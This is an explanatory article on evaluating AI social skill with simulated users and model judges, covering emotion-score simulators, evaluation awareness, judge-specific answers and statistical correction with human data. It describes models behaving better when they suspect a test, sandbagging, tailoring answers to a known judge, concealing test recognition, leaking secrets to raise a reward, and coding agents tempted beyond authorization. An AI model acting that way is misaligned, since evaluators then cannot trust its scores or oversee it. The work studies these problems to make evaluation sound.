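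The trained model's advantage looked small when Sun and colleagues tested it, using GPT-5-nano both to play the other character and to judge the conversation. On their scale, the *Sotopia-RL* model scored 0.312, GPT-5-nano 0.310 and the much stronger GPT-5.4 0.300. Their own 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.470, but GPT-5-nano had also supplied the feedback during its training, so it may have learned either to deal with people or to produce responses that GPT-5-nano rates highly. Testing it with a different judge and partner would help to show which, and testing it in conversations with people would do so more directly.

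When Sun and colleagues trained a model on a single score that combined all the judge's ratings, it got worse at keeping secrets as training went on. A model trained this way will reveal secrets if doing so improves its other ratings enough to raise the total. The model kept secrets better when it also learned from the judge's written criticism.

### Simulators that report how they feel

The obvious measure of success in emotional support is how the other person feels afterwards. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, built a simulator that reports this as a number. The "sentient agent" is an ordinary language model whose instructions give it a personality, a background story, a goal and a hidden intention, such as wanting to vent without getting advice. The method doesn't require it to feel anything.

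After each message from the test-taker, the simulator goes through two steps. In the first, it reasons through a set of questions about how its character would react, writes down the character's thoughts and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100:

(new emotion, thoughts) = f(character, conversation so far, previous emotion)

In the second, it writes a reply that fits the new emotion. The test-taker's score is the emotion score at the end of the conversation. Making the reply and the score depend on each other is useful because a test-taker that hurts the character's feelings has to deal with a hurt character on the next turn.

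Zhang and colleagues checked the emotion score against the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of a counselling relationship, and found a correlation of 0.82. But DeepSeek-V3, the default simulator, filled in the questionnaire instead of a client or counsellor, by rating the thoughts the simulator had written to explain its emotions. Thoughts written to justify a low score will sound like those of someone who doesn't feel understood. A second correlation, of 0.79 with empathy in the dialogue, also used DeepSeek-V3's ratings. These figures show that the model is consistent with itself, but they are very weak evidence that the emotion score matches how people would feel.

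The researchers also asked four people to read 100 dialogue contexts and say whether the character's emotion should go up or down. The simulator agreed with each person 85.3% of the time on average, more often than the people agreed with each other (78.5%). This evidence comes from outside the model, but it covers only the direction of a single change. The final score also depends on the size of every change, and small errors in the same direction would add up over a conversation. The annotators were predicting a fictional character's feelings, and people who read about a quarrel can misjudge how it feels to be in one.

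Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with three other simulators gave similar rankings of ten test-takers, with rank correlations of at least 0.84, though all four simulators may share the same quirks. Zhang and colleagues also compare their ranking with that of Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The two rankings correlate at about 0.77 across the 18 models in their table, which doesn't support their conclusion, based on the differences, that social cognition is unrelated to general helpfulness. The rankings may differ because the emotion score measures something Arena misses, or because it measures social cognition badly.

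Using one model as both partner and judge also removes a safeguard. If a simulated friend cheers up too easily, a separate judge might at least notice that the test-taker offered only platitudes, but a model that plays both roles will score the platitudes as effective.

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 supportive conversations, using the final emotion score as the reward. Its test score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, compared with 79.9 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 was the default simulator in both training and testing. They call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change in the score through explicit reasoning. In mathematics, though, a verifiable reward is one that a program can check against a correct answer, and these conversations have no correct answer.

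Two of their other results suggest that the 79.2 overstates the improvement. In casual conversation, tested with the same kind of simulator, the trained model scored only 62.1, while GPT-4o scored 80.9. The trained model still did much better than the 37.8 it scored before training, so some of what it learned carried over. They also trained versions that replied without reasoning first. These versions tended to fall back on stock reassurances such as "I'm here for you", which the researchers describe as lacking empathy specific to the situation, but they still scored 61.7 and 68.3, depending on the training method. A simulator that gives stock phrases such high scores is easier to comfort than many people would be.

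## What changes when the AI system forms a view of its examiner?

A model trained on a judge's ratings can repeat what the judge likes without recognizing the judge. A capable test-taker may also draw conclusions about its examiner during the conversation, as Piaget's children and Orne's volunteers did. It might infer that its partner is a language model, that the conversation is a test, or that its scorer prefers a certain kind of answer.

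*Interlocutor awareness* is a model's ability to infer who or what it is talking to and adapt to it. *Evaluation awareness* is its recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test. A model can have either without the other. A hotel's booking agent that deals all day with travellers' booking software could be right that its partner is a model but wrong to conclude that it is in a test. It could also recognize a test in which its partner is a person. Saying that a model suspects a test means only that its answers or internal states distinguish tests from real use, which doesn't require conscious belief.

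*TRACER* (2026), which trains a model to play users, reports why people judged simulated users to be non-human. With simulators built on Gemini and Doubao models, people cited a lack of human imperfections, such as typos, fillers and unfinished sentences, in 94% to 99% of cases, and information overload in 78% to 87%.

Cues that an interaction is a test can come from the task instead of the partner. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the person making a request seemed to already know what a good answer would look like, and whether a slightly wrong answer would harm anyone. Cues to a judge's preferences can be explicit, such as an instruction that names the judge, or indirect. For example, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often understood the precise purpose of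 a safety test, which would make it easier to guess what counts as a good result.

### How suspicion biases a score

Recognizing a test does not affect a system's score unless the system also behaves differently as a result. Let *t* be the chance that it suspects a test during testing, and *u* the chance that it suspects one in real use. Let S be its average score when it is suspicious and N its average score when it is not. Then

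score in the test = t × S + (1 − t) × N

score in real use = u × S + (1 − u) × N

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

bias = (t − u) × (S − N)

This assumes that S and N are the same in both settings, so it leaves out every other way a simulator or judge could be wrong.

In an invented example, system A is more considerate when it suspects a test, while system B behaves the same either way.

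| | Score when suspicious | Score otherwise | Score in the test | Score in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

System A suspects it is being tested with probability 0.8 during testing and 0.1 in real use. Suspicion raises its score by 2 points, so the test overstates its real-use performance by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points. The test puts A ahead of system B by 0.6 points, although B is better by 0.8 points in real use. B may recognize the test every time, but this doesn't bias its score because its behaviour doesn't change.

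Making the test harder to recognize steadily reduces the bias but may not correct the ranking. A's test score is 6 + 2*t*, which exceeds B's whenever *t* is above 0.5. If the evaluator lowers *t* from 0.8 to 0.6, the bias falls from 1.4 points to 1.0, but A still wrongly ranks above B.

The bias can also be negative. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave badly in a simulation because its actions have no consequences there, or deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities (*sandbagging*). A system that spends less effort consoling someone it takes to be a program would score lower with a simulated partner than with people. The same formula covers this case if *t* and *u* stand for the chance that the system takes its partner for a model.

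### Can models tell who they are talking to?

*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify one another from their writing. The responses came from five model families (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) and included maths solutions, computer code, article summaries, dialogue, and answers to moral and political questions. Another model then read a single response and chose from a list the family that had produced it.

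Models did best with their own family, and many recognized more than 90% of its responses. But this figure doesn't count the responses from other families that they wrongly claimed for their own. Choi and colleagues therefore also report the F1 score, which combines the share of a family's responses that a model finds (recall) with the share of its guesses for that family that are right (precision):

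F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On maths problems, GPT models had an F1 score of 0.37 for recognizing GPT. A model that always answered "GPT" would score 0.33 if the five families were equally common, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2. On maths, at least, models may seem better at recognizing their own family mostly because they name it often.

Familiarity with a model's writing also seemed to help. Accuracy was 33.8% for models released before the identifier's training data ended and 14.9% for those released later. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to the identifier having seen the older models' output in training. Random guessing among five families would score 20%, so these results give no sign that models could recognize newer ones. Test-takers often face simulators as new as themselves and would presumably struggle to identify them.

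However, a test-taker can notice that its partner is not human without being able to name it. Meshi and colleagues asked a small Gemini model to tell their human shoppers' conversations from simulated ones. It was right 57% of the time, while always answering "human" would have scored about 54%. A much simpler program that used only the words and word pairs in each conversation reached 92%. After training on examples, the Gemini model reached 99%. The conversations therefore contained plenty of cues, but the model made little use of them before that training, even when asked to tell the conversations apart.

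A model can also learn to detect only certain kinds of simulator. A detector trained on conversations with a simulator that had only written instructions recognized just 4% of the conversations from a simulator trained on human data. A detector trained on the second, more realistic simulator recognized 96% of the conversations from the first. AI systems that have encountered many realistic simulators in training may therefore easily detect cruder ones.

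### Can models tell that they are in a test?

According to Li and colleagues, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use in 2025. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model used software tools to carry out tasks.

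Li and colleagues used 746 newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and 12 newer models. They first used a fifth of the transcripts to choose, for each model, up to five questions that best brought out its ability to recognize tests. A transcript's score was the share of those questions on which the model answered "test". The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests.

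The best score rose from 0.83 to 0.89 between the two studies, but both the transcripts and the questions changed, so the rise does not measure progress. Using one fixed set of questions for all models can lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, more than the 0.06 rise.

Some of what looks like test detection may also be a reaction to which model wrote the transcript. Li and colleagues had six models judge real-use transcripts from all six. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores, when ideally it would explain none. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. A study that took its real conversations from Claude and its tests from other models could therefore overstate how well models recognize tests.

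These figures also don't transfer directly to tests of social skill. The test transcripts were mostly short questions and answers, and the models read them afterwards and were explicitly asked to identify the source of each one. A model in the middle of a conversation with an angry customer has less text to judge from and isn't asked that question.

### Why silence proves little

Evaluators often look for evaluation awareness by reading what a model writes, including its reasoning before a reply. Li and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned that it might be in a test in up to a third of its runs in one set of safety tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a report that a developer publishes with a new model) gave a rate that rose from 20% to 80% during training.

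Counting how often models mention a test gives only a lower bound on how often they recognize one, because a model may recognize a test and change its behavior without saying so. Models that don't reason before answering mentioned a test in under 1% of cases, but they did not obviously behave as if they were unaware of it. Even a model that reasons in writing may leave out something that affects its answer. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview on this limitation.

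*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes, which are simple classifiers, trained on the internal states of six models could separate test prompts from real-use prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. The models therefore carried some information about the difference, whether or not they mentioned it. But a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, and it may respond to the subject or format of the prompts rather than to whether they are tests.

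To find out whether the information affects behaviour, researchers have to change it. Li and colleagues cite several experiments that did this, including one in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Researchers strengthened or removed internal signals related to test awareness, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. These experiments are the most direct evidence that recognising a test can affect behaviour, but they concern safety rather than tact or empathy. Outside evaluators also can't repeat them on a model whose internal states they can't access.

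Asking the model whether it is being tested gives something closer to an upper bound, since Li and colleagues reason that a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The rate at which a system suspects a test in an ordinary run, *t* in the formula, would then lie between the rate at which it mentions one and the rate at which it can detect one. The upper bound depends on honest answers, though, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether models give them.

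### Answers for a particular judge

Choi and colleagues also examined whether telling a model who will judge its answers changes them. The model answered each question twice, once with the judge's name and once without it, and the judge chose between the two answers. For most pairs of models, the answers written for a named judge won more often than they lost.

DeepSeek was an exception. When it was told that it would be its own judge, its informed answers won only 0.63 times for every loss, or about 39% of the decided comparisons. With Choi and colleagues' samples of 100 questions, chance alone could easily produce ratios between about 0.7 and 1.5 for a single pair, so the general tendency across pairs is better evidence than any one ratio, including DeepSeek's.

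The researchers supplied the judge's name in this experiment, so it shows only that models can adapt to a judge they know about. The low accuracy for newer models suggests that they often couldn't identify the judge unaided. Choi and colleagues recommend hiding the models' identities during evaluations. This is easy and removes the most obvious cue, but it won't help if the model being tested has already learned the judge's tastes in training.

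### Human or AI partner?

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) varied only the description of the partner in a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If all the players reason perfectly and expect the others to do the same, they all pick 0. People usually pick a number between 22 and 33.

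Kim had 28 models play a guessing game 50 times under each of three prompts, which were identical except that they described the opponents as "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Of these, 21 models guessed clearly lower against AI. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. The other seven, mostly older or smaller models, either made no clear distinction or showed odd patterns. GPT-3.5, for instance, guessed 50 against every opponent.

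The models may have learned from their training data that people rarely pick 0 in this game, and they may expect software to work out the perfect answer. This would explain the difference more simply than Kim's interpretation, self-awareness, because it doesn't require a model to represent itself. Calling the opponents "like you" also had little further effect. The 20-point gap describes only the 21 models that Kim selected because their guesses differed.

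The experiment still shows that one word about the partner can change what a model does. But each trial was a single guess, so it doesn't show how models treat people and programs in conversation. A closer test of social skill would vary the description of a customer in the same way and leave the complaint unchanged. If the replies were equally considerate, an evaluator would have less reason to worry about the system recognizing simulators.

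### When adapting is the skill

Choosing 20 against people and 0 against programs is good play. If people pick numbers between 22 and 33, two thirds of the average is between about 15 and 22, so picking 20 would usually beat picking 0. A system that treated every partner alike would be less skilled and no more honest.

Choi and colleagues found a more useful kind of adaptation in cooperative maths. One model explained how to solve a problem and another solved it, and the researchers gave the explainer the solver's name in some cases but not others. Including the name generally improved the solver's accuracy, by up to 10% for weaker solvers, apparently because the explainer gave them more structured help, much as a good teacher does with a struggling pupil. Strong solvers gained almost nothing.

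People also adapt to what they believe about a partner. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), participants played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Early on, they cooperated less with a partner described as a rule-based program than with one described as a language model. Some said they would betray the program early to see how it punished betrayal. Participants were more inclined to consider their partner's point of view when they believed the partner was human.

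An evaluator should therefore not try to train out all of a system's sensitivity to its partner. A customer's short replies and rising irritation are also cues about the partner, and a socially skilled agent should respond to them. Adaptation undermines the test only when the system is responding to a difference between the simulated partner and the target population. If a system offers no sympathy because its customer is obviously a program, it may be acting sensibly, but its score is no longer evidence of how it would treat a person. If the target population is other companies' booking software, the same behaviour should count in its favour.

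### Questionnaires since 2024

In 2024, Salecha and colleagues found that models gave more socially desirable answers to Big Five personality questionnaires once they could infer that they were being evaluated. *The Personality Trap* (2026) treats this as a reason to doubt that such questionnaires measure stable traits. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes models that avoided admitting to less admired values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but revealed them when prompted indirectly.

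O'Malley (2026) extended the idea to health in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*. Four OpenAI models from 2024 played a random member of the public and answered questionnaires about anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. The questions came either in separate conversations, which made the questionnaire hard to recognize, or all together. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly healthier or more virtuous when the questions came together. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27, but the same model reported drinking more alcohol.

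O'Malley cautions that the design can't separate the effect of recognizing a test from other effects of seeing the questions together, such as a more clinical tone. The average person scores about 3 on the depression questionnaire, so GPT-4o mini answered more realistically when it could recognize the questionnaire. More desirable answers can therefore be closer to the truth, and an evaluator who assumes that a model is more accurate when it doesn't suspect a test may be mistaken when the model is playing someone else.

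*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tests a questionnaire format meant to make it harder for models to look good. Nine models played 50 invented personalities and were told either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. When the models rated statements one at a time, the instruction to impress shifted scores significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. When they instead said which of two about equally flattering statements was more accurate, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant.

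The paired format generally recovered the assigned personalities somewhat less accurately, possibly in part because it collected 30 answers instead of 60. The experiment measured how models behave when told to impress, not when they merely suspect a test.

The questionnaire's paired format suggests a way to design conversations, although a questionnaire doesn't test conduct. If a scenario has one obviously nice reply, a system can make itself look good by giving it. That is harder when two good things conflict, such as reassuring a customer and being frank about a long delay.

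### Making a test harder to recognize

Realism ratings are the usual way to check whether a simulated conversation could pass for a real one, but they depend on the rater. The untrained Gemini model would have accepted as real many of the simulated shoppers that a word-counting program detected, so a conversation that fools one judge may not fool the test-taker. Using several detectors, including the test-taker and one trained for the purpose, would be safer.

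Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested whether coding assistants do more than the user has authorized. To make the test more realistic, they took 100 real coding sessions, had a model choose where to cut each one, and kept everything before the cut. A second model, the auditor, then took over as the user for up to three exchanges and made up the output of the software tools. It steered the session towards a temptation, such as a colleague's password in a nearby file. Judges scored only what the tested assistant did after the cut.

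To measure realism, a judge compared each transcript with real sessions from a separate set and picked the more realistic one. The original sessions won 43% of these comparisons, the continued ones 42%, and audits the auditor invented from scratch 29%. The 900 audits covered three assistants and three kinds of temptation. The assistant wondered whether it was being tested in five of them and never asserted that it was. It also wondered this in 1 of the 100 real sessions.

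These results are encouraging but weaker than they look. The 42% and 43% rest on only ten original sessions, and each continued transcript still contained its real opening. Differences between sessions accounted for 92% of the variance in the realism of the audits. Lim and Neo conclude that a continuation gets its realism from the opening, but a judge that based its ratings mostly on the opening would produce the same pattern. The real openings also came from sessions with Claude Code, and Li and colleagues found that models tend to see transcripts by Claude as more like real use, so some of the advantage over invented audits may come from which model wrote the text. The count of suspicious audits relies on what the assistants wrote, so it can't rule out suspicion they didn't express.

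The method could still suit tests of social skill. An evaluator could take a real customer's conversation up to the moment the customer gets angry, then let a simulator continue. The system would see authentic typos and a real grievance, but the simulator would have to keep up the customer's style. If a customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and then began writing in polished paragraphs, the change itself would look suspicious. The test would also not measure how well the system handles the opening, because another agent would already have won or lost the customer's trust.

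### Comparing suspicious and unsuspicious runs

An evaluator can also compare runs in which the system mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. Similar scores wouldn't show that suspicion is harmless, because the system may suspect a test without mentioning it. Suppose that system A, which scores 8 when suspicious and 6 otherwise, suspects a test in 80 runs out of 100 but mentions it in only 40. The 60 silent runs then include 40 suspicious ones and 20 unsuspicious ones, and their average is (40 × 8 + 20 × 6) ÷ 60, or about 7.3. The evaluator would see a difference of 0.7 instead of 2. If she used the silent runs to estimate the score in real use, she would expect 7.3 when the true figure is 6.2.

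Comparing suspicious runs with unsuspicious ones can also show an effect where none exists. Suppose a system scores 8 on easy scenarios and 4 on hard ones, whether or not it is suspicious. If half the scenarios are hard, and it suspects a test in 80% of the hard ones and 20% of the easy ones, its suspicious runs average 4.8 and its unsuspicious runs 7.2. Suspicion appears to lower the score by 2.4 points, but the entire difference arises because more of the suspicious runs are on hard scenarios.

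The evaluator can avoid both problems by running every scenario in two versions, one as usual and one without the most obvious signs of a test. If the second version lowers the chance that A suspects a test from 0.8 to 0.4, A's average falls from 7.6 to 6.8 while B's stays at 7, so B now ranks above A. She can see that A's score depends on the cues without knowing in which runs A was suspicious.

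The changes must not make the task harder or easier. Giving a simulated customer typos and half-finished requests makes it more lifelike but also harder to help, so either effect could explain a lower score. Details with no bearing on the task are safer to change. In one of Lim and Neo's audits, the assistant Kimi K3 remarked that an identifier the auditor had made up looked like a "fake mocked value". An evaluator could replace such an identifier with a genuine one without changing the task.

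## How can simulated and human conversations be combined into a sound estimate?

An evaluator whose simulated customers are too lenient can improve them until their conversations can replace human ones. Alternatively, she can accept their faults, collect some conversations with people, and use the difference between the human and simulated scores to correct the simulated ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) compares these strategies for surveys and experiments in which language models answer in place of participants. Its reasoning also applies to conversations.

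### Replacing people or correcting for them

Researchers who want to replace human participants with models usually show that the two give similar results in one setting, then use the model alone in a related one. This evidence can look strong even when models differ from people on many other effects. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people.

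Treating simulated and human behaviour as interchangeable requires strong assumptions. The model must not have seen the scenarios in training, because agreement with people on familiar scenarios is weak evidence of agreement on new ones. An evaluator can avoid this requirement by listing every scenario she cares about and testing people on a random sample of them. Replacing people with the model must also leave the averages that define the result unchanged, which high accuracy does not guarantee. In one demonstration that Hullman and colleagues describe, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet the estimate based on its labels was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Estimates become biased when the model's errors are correlated with whatever the researcher is comparing. For example, a simulator that is slightly too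 lenient with talkative agents could predict most scores closely and still favour the wrong agent.

Showing that the averages stay the same under simulation requires the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace. Hullman and colleagues therefore consider replacing human data with simulations suitable for exploring ideas but not for confirming them.

Statistical correction works even if the simulator is biased. It assumes that the tasks people do come from the same population as the tasks only simulators do, that nobody used the human conversations to build or adjust the simulator, and that there are enough human conversations to estimate the simulator's error. A better simulator makes the corrected estimate more precise.

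### Planning the test

The evaluator should first write down the claim, specifying the target population, the quantity and the standard. For example, an airline might want to know whether passengers who contact its chat agent about a cancelled flight would rate the agent at least 6 out of 10 on average. The evaluator can then draw 1,100 tasks from the airline's records, so that rebookings, refunds and furious passengers appear as often as they do in practice.

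Next, she chooses several simulated passengers built on different models, because extra runs with one passenger don't remove its bias towards particular agents. She should also hide some of them from the agent's developers. If the agent scores 8 with the passengers its developers know and 7 with hidden ones that are no harder for other agents, the developers have probably fitted it to the ones they know.

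Evaluators should choose simulators by how closely agents' success rates with the simulator match their success rates with people, not by how natural the simulator sounds. On τ-bench, the simulator introduced in *MIMESIS* (2026) had a calibration error of 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5.

Using several simulators doesn't remove the errors they share, which can be large. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models from four families answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, then compared their answers with real surveys. 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six models. That share may differ for conversations because they are more complicated than surveys.

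The evaluator should also choose the judge, its instructions and the scale before she sees any scores. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations treat a model judge's verdicts as true or correct them only roughly. If a judge passes 90% of good conversations and 30% of bad ones, an agent that handles 20% of conversations well will appear to handle 42% of them well (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30%).

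Human conversations can correct the judge's errors as well as the simulators', but only if a better judge scores the human conversations. In the airline's case, the passengers' own ratings define success, so a model can rate the simulated conversations while passengers rate their own. If the same model rated both and overrated courteous replies in both, the correction would not remove that error.

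### Matching people with simulators

The simulated passengers attempt all 1,100 tasks with the same settings throughout. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues go a little further in ImpactBench by giving the simulator fixed objectives for particular turns while letting it adapt its wording to each system's replies. This keeps conversations with different systems comparable without fully scripting them.

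People then attempt 100 of the tasks, chosen at random because simulators may be more lenient on some tasks than on others. The evaluator can include more furious passengers, as long as she knows each task's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Only the passenger should differ from the simulated conversations, as in the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues. Ideally, a different person does each task, since the evaluator learns less about passengers from ten conversations with one impatient person than from conversations with ten people.

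If the scores differ, the cause could be the simulated passengers, the judge, or both. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a design that can help separate these causes. It ran a simulated experiment alongside a human one, with each simulated user based on a participant's profile. In one condition, the simulated user ranked four models after reading the participant's own conversations with them. In the other, it ranked them after holding new conversations. In the airline example, suppose people rate their conversations at 6.2, and a model rates those same transcripts at 6.9 and the simulated conversations at 7.4. The judge then accounts for 0.7 points of the difference and the simulated passengers for 0.5.

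### The corrected estimate

The correction adds the average difference between people and simulators on the matched tasks to the simulators' average on the other tasks:

estimate = simulated mean + (human mean on matched tasks − simulated mean on matched tasks)

In the airline example, the simulated mean over the 1,000 unmatched tasks is 7.5. On the 100 matched tasks, simulators give 7.4 and people 6.2. The estimate is therefore 7.5 + (6.2 − 7.4) = 6.3.

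The simulated scores alone would have given a precise but wrong estimate. If scores have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of 1,000 simulated scores is 2 ÷ √1,000, or 0.06. The evaluator would therefore have reported 7.5 with a margin of about 0.12. The human scores alone give 6.2, with a standard error of 2 ÷ √100, or 0.20. The corrected estimate is slightly higher than 6.2 because the simulated scores were 0.1 lower on the matched tasks than on the others, which suggests that the matched tasks were a little harder than average.

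Whether the correction improves on the human scores alone depends on how well a simulated score predicts the human score on the same task. If both kinds of score have a standard deviation of 2 and correlate at ρ, the variance of their difference is 8 × (1 − ρ). The standard error of the corrected estimate is

standard error = √(8 × (1 − ρ) ÷ 100 + 4 ÷ 1,000)

This gives 0.14 if ρ is 0.8, but 0.24 if ρ is 0.3, which is worse than ignoring the simulators. With these numbers, the correction helps only if ρ is above 0.55, because below that, subtracting the simulated scores adds more noise than it removes.

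### Giving the simulators less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by letting the data decide how much the simulated scores should count. Their method refines *prediction-powered inference*, a way of combining a few real measurements with many cheap predictions. For an average score, the estimate is

estimate = human mean + λ × (simulated mean − simulated mean on matched tasks)

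With λ = 1, this is the plain correction. With λ = 0, it is the human mean, and the simulators have no influence. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased, because both simulated means estimate the same quantity and their difference is zero on average. The evaluator can therefore choose the λ that gives the smallest variance:

λ = covariance of human and simulated scores ÷ ((1 + n ÷ N) × variance of simulated scores)

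where *n* is the number of matched tasks and *N* the number of tasks that only simulators did. Since the two standard deviations are equal here, λ is simply ρ ÷ 1.1.

| | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, human scores alone | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Standard error, plain correction | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Weight λ | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Standard error, weighted correction | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Human conversations needed for the same precision without simulators | 239 | 109 |

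The weight protects the evaluator from a poor simulator but can't make the simulator useful. At a correlation of 0.3, the 1,100 simulated conversations are worth only nine extra human ones.

The guarantee of improvement also requires a sufficiently large sample of human conversations, as *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) notes. With ten matched tasks, the evaluator would estimate both the simulators' error and the weight from ten pairs of scores, and could easily get a bad weight and a misleadingly narrow interval.

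Robotics researchers have tried this design with real and simulated trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested robot arms that pick up toy kitchen items, using 60 matched trials at a time and hundreds of further simulations. Their method's confidence intervals remain valid in small samples. The simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% for one control program, where real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72, and by over 20% for another, where the correlation was 0.59.

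In one case from the second program, simulation saved nothing. Badithela and colleagues had placed each object in one of four positions, one of which was harder than the others both in reality and in simulation. When they left that position out, the correlation fell from 0.59 to about −0.05. The simulator could distinguish the hard position from the others but could not predict the remaining smaller differences. Similarly, simulated passengers may predict that a refund dispute will go worse than a seat change but not which refund disputes will go badly, so they may add little to a test made up of similar tasks.

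Gains in behavioural research have been modest so far. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The result was as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. By the formula above, with the same ten-to-one ratio, a gain of that size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. In two social surveys, the gains were up to 14%.

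Conversations may not do better, because people vary so much. Dou and colleagues found that two people with the same tutor and the same maths problem gave ratings more than a point apart in 56% of cases. The correction depends on the correlation between individual conversations, which will usually be lower than the 0.77 they found for group averages. The evaluator can raise it somewhat by running each simulated task several times and averaging the scores, as Badithela and colleagues did with their simulated trials. She has to do this for all 1,100 tasks to keep the matched and unmatched simulated scores comparable.

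The report should give the simulated, human and corrected means, the number of people and how the evaluator recruited them, and the correlation between the paired scores. If the correlation is 0.8, the airline could report a corrected mean of 6.3, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 6.5. Readers who saw only the 6.3 would not know that the simulators' scores were more than a point too high.

### What correction cannot repair

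The correction moves the estimate towards the people in the sample. *Lost in Simulation* found an 11-point gap between speakers of Standard American English and speakers of African American Vernacular English. With that gap, an evaluator who recruited only the first group would get a corrected estimate that was 11 points too high for the second. If she has people from both groups in the wrong proportions, she can reweight them. Hullman and colleagues describe a method that combines reweighting with a model of the outcomes and stays valid if either part is right. However, neither part can supply the reactions of people she never recruited. An estimate based only on paid role-players applies to role-players, not to stranded passengers.

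Correction can't fix a badly chosen measure either. Passengers might give high ratings to an agent that promises refunds the airline will never pay. More human conversations would make the estimate of those ratings more precise, but the ratings would still be a poor measure of the agent's social skill.

A correction for one agent may be wrong for the next. Badithela and colleagues point out that the gap between simulation and reality can vary with the task, the scoring and the system under test. Suppose the airline's developers retrain the agent with the simulated passengers and its simulated score rises from 7.5 to 8.3. Subtracting the old difference of 1.2 gives a predicted human rating of 7.1. But if the agent has only learned to score well with simulated passengers, people will still rate it at about 6.3, and the difference will now be about 2.0.

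Zerhoudi's results suggest that an old correction can carry over if the error is stable. Using data from seven countries, he estimated the models' average error on each survey question, then subtracted it from their answers for five other countries. The average error in those five fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, and it fell most for questions where the error had been similar across the first seven. When he applied corrections from unrelated questions instead, the error rose to 24.6 points. The evaluator can't assume that the error is stable for a retrained agent, but she could detect a large change with a small new sample. With 30 matched conversations and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the new difference is about 0.23, small enough to notice if the difference had grown from 1.2 to 2.0.

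Rare failures are hard to correct for because a small human sample may contain none. If an agent badly mistreats one passenger in 200, there is a 61% chance that 100 human conversations will include no such case. For some failures, such as a chatbot's mishandling of suicidal callers, the evaluator shouldn't collect human cases. Clinicians could play the callers, and she could compare simulators with people in milder conversations, but applying either result to a real crisis relies on the assumption of interchangeability. If the chatbot responds dangerously in 12 of 500 simulated crises, she can report that result but can't convert it into a rate for real callers.

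### How much human evidence does a claim need?

Debugging needs hardly any human conversations. If the airline's agent cancels the wrong booking, a developer can find the mistake in the transcript and fix it, whether a person or a simulator played the passenger. Regression tests, which check whether a new version still does what the old one did, also need hardly any. Running the same simulated tasks on both versions will reveal many accidental changes, though a small rise in the score may only mean that the new version suits the simulators better.

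A search for failures can also rely on simulators, including deliberately difficult ones like ImpactBench's. One transcript in which the agent reveals another passenger's address proves that this can happen, though people should still check whether a real passenger could plausibly have written the messages that led to it. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because simulators may never say the things that would have caused a failure.

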